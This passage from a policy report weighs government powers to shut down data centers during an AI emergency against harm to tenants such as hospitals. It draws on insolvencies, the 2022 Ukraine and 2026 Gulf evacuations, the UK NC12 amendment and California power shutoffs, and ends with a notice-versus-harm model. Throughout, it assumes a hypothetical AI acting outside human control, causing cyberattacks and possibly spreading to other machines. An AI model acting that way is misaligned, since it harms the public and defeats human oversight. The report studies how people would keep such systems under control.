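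Goodwin's dispute was over whether a government that closes a service for good reasons must also pay to protect its lawful users. In practice, the authorities accepted almost no such duty. Liquid Motors could not get a quick court order for its servers, and the government wanted Goodwin to pay to recover his own data. Both were American criminal cases, and proposed powers to close data centers could set a different rule. But neither case gives a hospital much reason to rely on suing for its data after a seizure.

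### When the deadline moved

| Case | First deadline | Did it move? | What happened to tenants | Who paid to keep the site or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e2, 2013 | Funding for 10 days, if customers paid | Yes, a buyer kept the sites open | Some left, several hundred stayed | Customers, then the buyer |
| Nirvanix, 2013 | 2 weeks | Yes, to about 6 weeks | Customers of several partners got their data out | Nirvanix, with a bankruptcy loan |
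| UKCloud, 2022 | About 6 weeks of state funding | Yes, to at most 7 months | All moved, with some difficulty | The government and customers |
| Parler, 2021 | 2 days at most | No | Only a basic page after 10 days | Nobody |
| Core IP, 2009 | No notice | No | About 50 businesses lost service | Nobody |
| Megaupload, 2012 | No notice | No | Lawful users still locked out years later | Carpathia, at first |

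In all three insolvencies, the deadline moved or the site stayed open. The people closing those sites did not object to keeping them running longer if someone paid the bills, which were small compared with the damage a sudden closure could have done. Amazon and the FBI, however, wanted the equipment out of use for reasons that payment from tenants would not have resolved.

An authority shutting down a dangerous AI would have a motive like the FBI's and would be dealing with tenants like UKCloud's. None of the six cases combines the two on a large scale. Core IP comes closest, if some people really did lose their emergency calls, and there the FBI gave tenants no notice. The British government waited at a cost of about £94,000 a day, but it might have decided differently if each day had also allowed an AI to do more harm, so we can't infer from UKCloud that governments always wait for hospitals.

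The insolvencies are more useful as evidence of how much time unprepared tenants need. Two weeks was too short for many customers who had only files to move, and six weeks looked too short for at least one NHS supplier that also had software to move. UKCloud's accounts showed it was in trouble more than a year before it collapsed, but some customers were still there at the end. Some tenants will always be waiting for a contract to end or for a rescue, and waiting can look sensible if deadlines are usually postponed. An authority that meant to keep to its deadline would have to persuade tenants that it would not postpone this one.

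Six cases are a small sample, and four are more than a decade old. Connections are faster now, but tenants also store more data and rely on more of their provider's own services. The failed providers were all much smaller than AWS, whose customers in the Gulf had to move because of a war in 2026. News coverage also distorts the sample in both directions. Reporters had little reason to cover a provider that closed quietly with a year's notice, and they may never have heard about a small clinic that missed a deadline and lost its files.

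## Evacuations in wartime: Ukraine in 2022 and the Gulf in 2026

Banks and government agencies in Ukraine in 2022, and in the Gulf in 2026, had to move their systems out of data centers that an enemy might destroy at any time. UKCloud's customers had risked losing their provider, but they faced no physical attack. The best-documented move in Ukraine took place while the old data centers still worked, whereas many tenants in the Gulf started only after drones had struck.

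### Ukraine's state registers

Ukrainian law used to require some government and private data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed this about a week before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, according to Amazon, one of the first companies to answer the government's call for help. Without that change, sending the data abroad in the first days of the war would have required a new law.

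AWS had also been helping Ukrainian organisations defend against hackers, so its engineers could quickly set up secure contact with the ministries. AWS and the government seem to have prepared little else. On the day of the invasion, AWS staff and Ukraine's ambassador in London were still working out which records to back up, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine hails "priceless" help from Amazon Web Services*. They chose the population register and records of land and property ownership, tax payments and education. AWS sent Snowball storage devices, which reached Ukraine about three days later.

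By the fourth month of the war, AWS had received more than 10 petabytes from 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies. By November 2023, the total had reached 15 petabytes, and 161 state registers and 356 organisations had moved, according to Nextgov's *How a push to the cloud helped a Ukrainian bank keep faith* (2023). If both totals count the same things, two-thirds of the data left in the first four months and the rest took about another year and a half.

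These totals don't show how long each agency took, or how many could run their services from abroad rather than just having a saved copy. A copy of the land register preserves the evidence of who owns which field, but a buyer can't check it until someone sets up software to search it. AWS also helped the land registry set up that software. It put more than $105 million into supporting Ukraine, which is more help than most tenants could expect from a provider.

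### PrivatBank

PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, is state-owned and has about 20 million customers, and it had to keep taking payments while it moved. Its chief operating officer, Mariusz Kaczmarek, told the Ukrainian technology site DOU that half of the payments between the country's institutions pass through PrivatBank, and that a bank of that size could not physically run on paper. The interview, *That was absolutely a world record*, is the fullest account of the move. PrivatBank was leaving two data centers of its own, so it didn't have to compete with hundreds of other customers trying to leave at the same time.

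The bank had two data centers so that it could survive the loss of one, but both were in Ukraine. It had discussed invasion scenarios but had not planned for an attack from all directions. At the start of the war, rockets landed within 200 metres of one of its data centers, according to PrivatBank (2023). The bank could not have prepared a standby site abroad, because the rules barred Ukrainian banks from processing their data outside the country.

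Some earlier choices helped PrivatBank move to the cloud. It ran its software on large numbers of ordinary servers, which are easier to reproduce in a cloud than the mainframes (very large central computers) that many older banks still use. Most of its office staff had learned to work remotely during the pandemic. The bank also had some experience with AWS, because it already used one of its services to protect websites from floods of hostile traffic.

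Ukraine's central bank first let banks store backups in the cloud and then, on March 8, let them operate from it. PrivatBank began its move on March 10 and finished in 43 days, Kaczmarek told The National (2023). In that time it moved more than 3,500 servers, 270 critical applications and 4 petabytes of data, according to the bank's first statement. The bank later raised the data figure to 6 petabytes. AWS says the whole move took two months.

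Sending 4 petabytes in 43 days requires an average of 8.6 Gbps, and sending 6 petabytes requires 12.9 Gbps. A single 10 Gbps connection could have carried 4 petabytes with six days to spare, but not 6 petabytes. It is unclear whether copying or rebuilding determined how long the work took.

PrivatBank said a project of this size normally takes at least a year and a half. Finishing in 45 days would cut that by about 92%. Kaczmarek estimates that a normal move takes two to three years, including six to eight months to choose a provider and collect approvals before moving anything.

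The bank saved some of this time by copying its systems onto the AWS products closest to what it already had, instead of redesigning them. It also assigned nearly 500 of its 2,500 IT staff to the move, and many of them worked day and night. That comes to at most 22,500 person-days, or about 83 for each application. Managers had to persuade specialists who wanted to join the army that moving the bank was also a way of fighting, and they gave the state a list of people they needed to keep. Fewer than 100 IT staff left for the army.

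PrivatBank also had less time for testing, and this affected customers. Engineers switched systems off at night and set them up again in the cloud, but this failed on two or three days. On the Saturday before Easter, they changed technologies twice after running into problems, and some customers could not pay for things. The bank reports less than 50 hours of downtime in total, or under 5% of the period. That is a good result for a bank under bombardment, but South Korean rules allow just three hours for a bank's core business.

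PrivatBank needed separate arrangements for its connections to Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT, the network that banks use for international transfers. It rented a small amount of hardware in a foreign data center for these connections, and later moved its card connection to a cloud service run by Visa.

Another organisation moved as fast as PrivatBank. Hryhorii Tatsyi told McKinsey that his team there moved more than 1,000 servers in three months without a business outage, by working at least 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Both accounts come from people describing their own success. They do show that a large organisation can leave within weeks if its old systems keep running and it has hundreds of capable engineers, but a hospital with ten IT staff could not copy the method.

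### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states with drones and missiles. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon's data centers because the company supported the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

The timeline below comes mostly from AWS's service log (AWS, 2026). Times are in UTC; the UAE is four hours ahead and Bahrain three. Each region had three availability zones.

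| Date and time | What happened | AWS's advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, about 12:30 | Objects hit a data center in the first UAE zone and start a fire, and the fire department cuts the power | Use the region's other zones |
| March 1, 20:14 | The first zone still has no power | Consider other regions, if possible |
| March 2, about 06:00 | A second UAE zone and one zone in Bahrain fail within minutes of each other | Leave the UAE region; in Bahrain, use the other zones |
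| March 2, 14:22 | Two UAE zones are still down | Restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe |
| March 3, 00:20 | AWS confirms that drones caused the damage | Consider backing up data and moving out of the Middle East |
| March 3, 09:04 | The UAE's S3 storage is accepting new files more reliably but still struggles to return old ones | Move now |
| About March 23 | News outlets report a second disruption in Bahrain | Keep moving |
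| April, exact date not given | A second Bahrain zone fails and the region goes offline | Restore from remote backups |
| April 30 | AWS expects repairs in both regions to take several months | Move whatever is still accessible |
| September 15 | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone | Ask AWS for help with moving |

The fire department cut off both the mains supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A public authority therefore cut power to a cloud data center without notice to the tenants, though it did so to fight a fire in one building.

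AWS first told customers to use the neighbouring zones, which was reasonable advice for an ordinary power failure. It said on the first evening that anyone running across several zones was unaffected. About 17 hours after the first strike, one of the neighbouring zones failed too, so a customer who had followed the advice could have rebuilt its systems in a building that was about to lose power. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that losing two zones at once broke the standard recovery plan of spreading a service over several zones.

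Customers also had to decide with poor information. According to The Stack, AWS did not say that drones were responsible until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. A customer that knew about the drones on the first afternoon might have guessed that more were coming and moved its systems out of the region at once.

The estimates of repair time were even less useful. AWS said on March 1 that recovery was several hours away, on March 2 that it would take at least a day, and on April 30 that it would take several months. In September it told some customers that their data would not be recovered. A manager who heard the first estimate could sensibly have chosen to wait, since failover is risky and the problem seemed likely to be over by evening.

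The strikes also disrupted the tools that customers needed in order to leave. Many applications have a fixed internet address that users and partners rely on. For more than 13 hours after the first strike, customers could not move these addresses from their failed servers to new ones. AWS fixed this at about 02:00 on March 2, four hours before the second zone failed. The second failure then disrupted the console and command-line tool that customers use to control their AWS systems, and AWS took about 15 hours to restore even part of the console. In Bahrain, changes to DNS records took longer than usual to spread. In a planned shutdown, a provider could avoid much of this by running these tools from another region before the power goes off.

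In mid-November, the latest entries on both regions in AWS's log were still the statements of September 15. In them, AWS said it was still trying to recover the two remaining zones in the UAE and replace the damaged equipment, and it promised an update "in the coming months". It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, as *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) also reported.

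### Which tenants recovered first

By about March 4, several companies had recovered from outages or slowdowns, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. They included the ride-hailing company Careem, the food delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa, and two payments firms, Alaan and Hubpay. The app and contact center of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) were still down that morning.

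The evidence doesn't show that the technology companies had better recovery plans than ADCB. EnterpriseAM does not describe what any of them had prepared. ADCB blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS. Three other lenders, Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic and First Abu Dhabi Bank, also had outages, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* reported on March 3 that it was unclear whether the damage at AWS had caused any of the outages. ADCB may have had a worse plan, a more complicated system, stricter rules about where its data could go, or a different problem.

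EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, says it restored its website by moving to another AWS region and filling in missing data by hand from copies on its own machines, which took two or three days. Its remote copy was evidently incomplete. A news site is far simpler than a bank, which would need much longer to fill gaps in its ledger by hand and would then have to prove that every balance was correct.

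### Permission to send data abroad

The UAE and other Gulf countries usually require banks to keep customer data inside the country. After the strikes, the UAE's central bank gave banks short-term "no-objection certificates" that let them move some data to foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (March 10, 2026). The permission therefore came at most nine days after the first strike, and possibly much sooner. The article does not say when the central bank issued the certificates or how long banks had waited for them.

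The dates are clearer in Ukraine, where banks received permission to operate from foreign data centers 12 days after the invasion. PrivatBank finished its move 57 days after the invasion, so waiting for permission took about a fifth of that time. The wait probably delayed the move by slightly less than 12 days, because the central bank had already let banks store backups in the cloud, and PrivatBank could have planned while it waited.

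| Tenants | Permission to move abroad | Time after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government agencies | Law passed before the invasion | None |
| Ukrainian banks | Central bank's permission of March 8, 2022 | 12 days |
| UAE banks | Central bank's certificates, reported on March 10, 2026 | 9 days at most |

Twelve days matters far more to a bank that could fail over in three hours than to one that needs six weeks to move. Residency rules (laws that keep data in a particular country) can also stop a bank from preparing to fail over that quickly. PrivatBank could not build a standby site abroad until the war had started, so it had to build one while under attack. Emergency consent removes the legal obstacle, but the bank still lacks the copy it would otherwise have made in previous years.

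A government may want residency rules to keep its citizens' bank records out of reach of foreign courts and spy agencies, and its regulator needs to be able to inspect banks' systems. These rules usually treat storing a protected copy of the data abroad and running the bank from that copy as the same thing, but Ukraine's central bank separated them. A regulator could allow storage abroad in peacetime, with the data encrypted and the keys kept both at home and in a second safe place, and let banks run from the copy only in an emergency. After a shutdown warning, a bank would then need only the emergency permission, which the regulator could also write in advance.

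The Ukrainian central bank's permission lasts until two years after martial law ends, which gives banks time to plan an orderly return, while the UAE central bank's certificates are short-term. A bank that expects its permission to expire within weeks may hesitate to move its main systems, since it would soon have to move them back. As of March 10, Semafor had found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf, including Bahrain.

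### Bahrain between the disruptions

Bahrain came closest to testing an evacuation with notice. A drone landed near one AWS facility on the morning of March 2 and knocked out one zone, while the other two kept working. AWS's messages, preserved with their times in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), became more urgent over the next day and a half. At first AWS suggested moving to the other Bahrain zones. Later on March 2 it suggested exporting databases as a precaution, and that night it advised customers who could back up their data outside the region to consider doing so. Early on March 3 it posted a link to a script for copying S3 files to another region, and that afternoon it strongly recommended leaving.

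The region went offline sometime in April, so customers had between four and eight weeks after that recommendation. AWS says most of them moved their systems out in time. In an undated statement during the disruption, Amazon said a large number of customers were already running from other parts of the world. Neither statement gives a number or names a customer, so we cannot tell whether those who left included Bahrain's hospitals or were only small websites.

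It's also unclear how much of the region was working in late March. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported on March 24 that Amazon had confirmed a second disruption from nearby drones, without saying whether they had damaged its buildings. On the same day, W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) noted that AWS's public log had not changed since March 3, and that nobody had confirmed whether this was new damage or a continuation of the old. AWS's September account dates the failure of the second zone to April and doesn't mention March 23. Customers still in Bahrain may therefore have had only three weeks of reasonably normal service to leave.

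Some customers had not moved all their data before the region failed. AWS says it tried every way of restoring that data and gave up. It helped those customers restart elsewhere from backups "where available", which implies that some had no backups. These customers had already lost a neighbouring zone and received several increasingly blunt warnings, but they still left the only copy of some of their data in the region.

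AWS does not say why. Some may have trusted the two remaining zones, and some may have been legally unable to send data abroad. Others may have started and not finished. The proportions would be useful to know, because an authority could help a tenant that lacked permission or engineers but could do less for one that didn't believe the warning. The warnings also had no deadline, because AWS could not know when the next drone would come. An authority planning a shutdown can give a date and time.

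Most tenants seem to have left before the end, as at UKCloud, but a minority could not or did not. No evidence from Bahrain suggests that a few days would have been enough for tenants without a second site.

### How a strike differs from a chosen shutdown

The drone strikes in the Gulf caused structural damage and fires, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. An authority that switches off a data center would normally leave the disks intact, so AWS's failure to recover data six months after the strikes is not a reason to expect similar losses from a planned shutdown, unless the authority also destroys the machines.

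The tenants in the first UAE zone had no notice and no chance to shut down their systems properly. A database that loses power in the middle of a write can be left half-changed, and AWS warned that it would have to check the stored data carefully, and perhaps repair it, before bringing the two UAE zones back. Repair crews also had to wait until the buildings were safe to enter. After a planned shutdown, technicians could restart systems that they had closed properly, without waiting for a fire to be put out. Even one hour's notice would have let a prepared hospital in the first UAE zone send its most urgent records abroad.

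In one respect, moving data was easier for the wartime tenants than it would be in an AI emergency. Their governments and providers wanted the data moved, and Europe was safer than Kyiv or Dubai. Nobody had reason to search PrivatBank's 4 petabytes for something dangerous before releasing them. If inspections in an AI emergency halved the usable speed of a 10 Gbps connection, copying 4 petabytes would take 74 days instead of 37.

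## How shutdown powers treat the people who depend on the service

Unlike the governments of Ukraine and the Gulf states, a government that shuts down a data center itself has to decide what it owes the tenants, and lawmakers have written very little about that. The British amendment NC12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had put forward by early June 2026, is a detailed proposal for a power to shut down data centers. It would have added the power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services from hackers.

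### What NC12 would allow

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to order a shutdown in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, and that it had created a catastrophic risk. Under the amendment, a risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

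Closing a shared data center could itself disrupt essential services on that scale, for example by cutting several hospitals off from their records. The amendment does not require the minister to compare that disruption with the one the AI might cause. A sensible minister would make the comparison anyway, but nobody would have to record it.

The minister could close either a whole data center or only the AI systems in it, and this choice would matter more to most tenants than anything else in the amendment. If the minister closed only the AI systems, a hospital renting ordinary servers in the same building would keep its records and lose only any features that relied on that AI. But the minister would not have to try the narrower order first. The narrower order would work only if someone could identify the machines running the AI and be confident that it had not spread to others.

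An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that a company is still testing privately might fall outside the power. Sobel seems to have intended a broader power, since he told MPs that the switch would also cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

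Operators of data centers used for AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up a secure channel to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises meant to ensure that they can receive and carry out an order. The exercises would not have to involve tenants, so an operator could complete them successfully for years without a hospital learning whether its own standby site works.

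### What tenants would get

NC12 sets no notice period for tenants and imposes no duty to keep their services running. The only notice it requires is a written one to the operator or provider, which must give the minister's reasons but may come after the minister has acted. This requirement applies when officials themselves close premises or turn systems off because they believe someone is breaking the rules on shutdowns or is about to.

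That notice must also tell the operator or provider of its right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a shutdown order would have this right immediately, but the text mentions it only where officials have used their enforcement powers. The text does not give tenants this right. A hospital could still ask a court to review the minister's decision under general public law, but it would probably be offline while it waited.

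Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report explaining why and try to arrange a debate in each House. The report would not have to cover the effects on tenants. These requirements would help to prevent abuse of the power, but they would come too late to help most tenants. By then, those with a standby site should have recovered, and those with nothing hosted elsewhere could have been offline for a week.

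The conditions for reopening could be harder on tenants than the lack of notice. Before a data center could resume operations, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one. The amendment sets no time limit for this. A tenant that had shut down cleanly, with its disks intact, might expect to be back in two days but wait weeks for an investigation unrelated to its own systems.

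Some of these gaps could be filled later, because NC12 would allow ministers to set out the detailed powers in regulations, which could include a notice period or let critical tenants restart first. British hospitals and councils also have a general duty under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to plan how they would keep working in an emergency, but they cannot plan well for a shutdown without knowing how much warning to expect.

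### The sponsors' case and the Lords version

Eleven other MPs sponsored NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. In the June 16 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that the power would be a last resort and that a single major cyberattack by an AI could cost far more than preparing for a shutdown. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, said people must be able to switch off AI systems that act outside human control, and currently cannot.

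Sobel expected the costs to be minimal, because only "a handful of" data centers would need new equipment and some already had it. That estimate covers operators' compliance but leaves out tenants' second sites and the harm from an outage, which would probably be much larger. He also cited the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. This is a good reason to stop an AI that could carry out such attacks, but it also gives an idea of what hospitals might lose if the government shut down a data center running a similar supplier's systems.

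Sobel pointed to the Civil Contingencies Act as a legal precedent. The Act lets ministers make emergency regulations to protect, among other things, health services, communications and the supply of money. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. NC12 would let a minister interrupt some of those services, and it sets no expiry date for a shutdown order.

Sobel did not push NC12 to a vote. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Clement-Jones called the power a vital safety net. The revised definition of an emergency also covers AI systems that operate from data centers but are not widely available, so it would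 include a model still in private testing.

The Lords version also applies to AI providers, the companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. They would need equipment for shutting their systems down, and people who broke the rules could go to prison for up to two years. This might benefit tenants, because a minister would have less reason to close the whole building if each AI company could reliably stop its own systems. But this version sets no notice period for tenants either. The peers also renumbered the clause without updating its cross-references, so the route to the High Court now depends on a subsection about prison terms.

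A separate amendment from Kidron would do more to help officials find critical tenants. The bill regulates data centers above a certain size, and the amendment would let the regulator, Ofcom, regulate smaller ones too after considering their customers and their links to essential services. Officials who had already done that work would have a much better idea of whom to warn.

### The government's answer

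The Cabinet Office, which leads the British government's work on AI safety, rejected the proposed switch on September 11, 2026. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, also took this to mean the government opposed a new last-resort power.

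This is a strong argument against relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs in American data centers. The argument is weaker for a model running in a British data center, because closing the building would at least stop that copy. The government's stated reasons did not concern hospitals or banks, so a future government that changed its mind about the switch would still have to decide how to treat tenants.

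Ministers have not ruled out all new powers. A week before the rejection, they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but might accept narrower measures. A power to restrict access to one AI system would affect the organisations that use it, but not tenants that only rent servers nearby.

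The committee of peers examining the bill had moved past the proposed clause by early September, because UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at a later point in the bill. A Grand Committee does not hold votes, so a single objection can block an amendment. Clement-Jones and Kidron could try again at a later stage, but government opposition makes success unlikely.

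The government proposed its own amendment on October 19, while the bill was still before Parliament. The amendment is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and an industry consultation are to follow. This is a change from February, when a minister declined to add AI-specific reporting because the bill was "technology-agnostic", as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. Better incident reports might help officials identify which machines an AI is using and avoid closing a whole building.

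### American and European rules

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to protecting people who depend on an AI system. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. It would also have required a developer shutting down a model to "take into account, as appropriate, the risk" that the shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

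This clause would have made developers consider the consequences, but it set no notice period, and the words "as appropriate" left them a lot of discretion. It also covered only stopping a model, which is a smaller step than closing a building. A related section would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a particular customer was using to train or run models, so other customers could have carried on. Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, so his veto is weak evidence of whether the infrastructure clause was a good idea.

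California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, dropped the shutdown requirement and the clause that went with it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, requires state restrictions on the lawful use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A tenant could argue that closing an entire data center to stop one AI is not narrowly tailored, but it would probably have lost its servers by then. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* mentions efforts in the United States similar to the British ones.

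The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and gives the model's provider procedural rights. DORA, the law on banks' technology that has applied since January 2025, protects tenants better. As a last resort, financial supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of a critical technology provider. They must consider whether this would endanger the continuity of a bank's business and give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan.

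Unlike NC12, DORA therefore ties notice to evacuation time, but it sets no number of hours or days. It is designed for a provider that fails to fix problems its supervisors have identified, which is a much slower process than an AI emergency. It also protects only financial firms, so a hospital using the same provider would have no equivalent right.

### Power shutoffs in California

Electricity companies in California have much more experience of deliberately cutting off a service that hospitals need. In dry, windy weather, they switch off power lines that might start fires. The practice spread after a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) line started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. State law requires the companies to plan for how shutoffs will affect emergency services, health and communications infrastructure, and patients who rely on electrical equipment at home.

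In 2019 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates these companies, set targets for how far ahead they should warn of a shutdown. The table lists each target and what a data center tenant could do in that time, based on the copying speeds and recovery times given earlier.

| Target time before the shutoff | Who should get the warning | What a data center tenant could do in that time |
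|---|---|---|
| 48 to 72 hours | Emergency services, hospitals, water and phone companies, and other critical facilities | Copy 216 to 324 TB at 10 Gbps, or restore remote backups if machines are available |
| 24 to 48 hours | All other affected customers | Copy 108 to 216 TB at 10 Gbps |
| 1 to 4 hours, if possible | Everyone affected | Fail over to a standby site, or shut systems down cleanly |

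Even the longest of these warnings would not leave enough time to move a 500 TB imaging archive at 10 Gbps, though a tenant with a tested standby site would have ample time to switch to it.

The companies did not always meet the targets. In October 2019, PG&E carried out three large rounds of shutoffs that cut off customer accounts about 1.9 million times in total. The commission later found that about 50,000 customers had received no advance notice, including more than 1,100 enrolled in a programme for people with medical needs. That is a failure rate of under 3%, not counting any customers who were warned later than the rules intended. PG&E's website also failed for much of the first shutoff, while customers were trying to find out whether they would lose power.

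Hospitals generally kept running on the generators the law requires them to have. People using medical equipment at home were more vulnerable. Robert Mardis, a 67-year-old Californian who used oxygen at home, died about 12 minutes after PG&E cut the power to his area. His family linked his death to the shutoff, but the autopsy attributed it to severe heart disease. Deaths from shutoffs are difficult to count because many of the people most at risk, like Mardis, were already seriously ill.

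The shutoffs also disrupted mobile phone service, which customers might not have thought of as depending on a power line. In late October 2019, more than half of the cell sites in Marin County, north of San Francisco, were out of service, so some people lost the signal they needed to receive further warnings. Tenants could similarly lose the means to alert their staff if their emergency contact lists or staff messaging ran in the data center that was closing.

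In 2021 the commission penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of the 2019 shutoffs, but deducted $86 million for credits the company had already given customers. The commission also told power companies to help critical facilities work out how long they could run without electricity, and to restore power within 24 hours of the danger passing where safe. It required mobile phone companies to have 72 hours of backup power in areas with a high fire risk. PG&E gave portable batteries to some customers with medical needs and installed switches that let it cut off smaller areas. A data center operator would be taking a similar approach if it could isolate an AI's machines without cutting power to the rest of the building.

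### Where the comparison fails

Forecasters can usually predict dangerous winds several days ahead, so a power company can often give 48 hours' notice without increasing the risk of fire. Nobody can forecast an AI emergency this way. Officials may learn of one only after the harm has begun, and each hour of notice might then allow more harm.

A power company restores electricity once the wind has dropped and crews have inspected the lines, usually within a few days, so customers in California can guess the length of an outage from the weather forecast. But under NC12, a data center would stay closed until its operator had completed an investigation and made changes.

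A hospital that loses grid power can run a generator without any information from the power company. If it loses access to records in a cloud data center, it needs a copy of its own data, made before the data center closes. The nearest equivalent to a generator is a backup on the hospital's premises, like the servers in the University of Maryland's radiotherapy clinics, but many hospitals have such backups for only some of their systems or have none.

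Power companies can also more easily find the people they need to warn, because every customer has a meter at a known address, while a cloud provider may not know who its indirect tenants are. In California, when a customer with medical needs doesn't confirm receiving a warning, the power company is supposed to keep trying, if necessary by sending someone to ring the doorbell. A cloud provider could still do the same for its critical tenants by phoning a named person at each hospital until somebody answers.

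## Weighing notice against speed in an AI emergency

Notice lets tenants protect themselves, but if an AI is already doing harm, each hour of notice also gives the AI another hour to run.

### A model of the choice

Let T be the notice in hours and H the harm the closure would do if no tenant had prepared to leave. Let s(T) be the share of that harm that remains after T hours of notice, and A(T) the harm the AI does during those hours. The expected loss is

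L(T) = H × s(T) + A(T)

Longer notice reduces the harm the shutdown does to the data center's tenants, but it gives the AI more time to do harm. The authority should add another hour of notice as long as that hour would spare the tenants more harm than the AI would do in it.

In an invented example, H is 100 units and s(T) = e^(−T/24), so notice removes about 63% of the harm to tenants after one day and 86% after two. A unit could be a number of deaths or a sum of money, provided that it measures both kinds of harm. The first hour of notice saves about 4.1 units, and each later hour saves slightly less. If the AI does a steady h units of harm an hour, the best notice is

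T = 24 × ln(100 / 24h)

or zero if that comes out negative. At 1 unit an hour, the best notice is about 34 hours. The total loss is then 58 units, compared with 100 for closing at once. At 5 units an hour, the best notice is zero, because even the first hour costs more than it saves.

The AI's harm could also grow. If it starts at 0.5 units an hour and doubles every 6 hours, the best notice is about 13.5 hours, with a loss of 73 units. An official who mistook this for a steady 1 unit an hour and gave 34 hours would face a loss of about 240 units, far worse than giving no notice. The opposite mistake, giving 13.5 hours when the harm is steady at 1 unit an hour, adds only about 12 units to the loss from the best choice. An official who can't tell whether the harm is growing should therefore lean towards the shorter notice.

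### Why only a few lengths of notice make sense

A tenant that needs three days to move gains little from two days' notice, so the next table replaces the smooth curve with steps, again using invented numbers. The harm to tenants includes harm during recovery after the closure. With no notice, a hospital with a standby site therefore loses a few hours of service, and a tenant with everything in one building loses far more.

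| Notice | What tenants can do | Harm to tenants | Total if the AI does 1 unit an hour | Total at 5 units an hour | Total at 0.5 units an hour, doubling every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 hour | Orderly stop, printed summaries, most urgent records copied | 80 | 81 | 85 | 81 |
| 4 hours | Failover to standby sites | 60 | 64 | 80 | 63 |
| 24 hours | Restoring remote backups elsewhere | 45 | 69 | 165 | 110 |
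| 6 weeks | Full move | 0 | 1,008 | 5,040 | Too large to mean anything |

Four hours is now the best choice in all three cases, including the one where no notice was best under the smooth curve. The curve did not show this because it spreads the savings too evenly over time. In the table, the first hour of notice saves 20 units and the next three save almost 7 each. The following 20 hours save less than 1 unit each, and later hours save about 0.05 each on average. Extending the notice from 24 hours to 48 would save nothing, because no tenant in the example finishes anything in between.

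If the AI does harm at a steady rate, the authority should wait a full day when that rate is below 0.75 units an hour, four hours when it is between 0.75 and about 6.7, one hour when it is between 6.7 and 20, and not at all when it is higher. Other numbers would change these thresholds, but the early hours would probably still be the most valuable, since prepared tenants can use them and unprepared ones would need weeks. Giving enough notice for a full move makes sense only if the AI is doing almost no harm, and then there would be little reason to shut down the data center.

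### How fast the harm might grow

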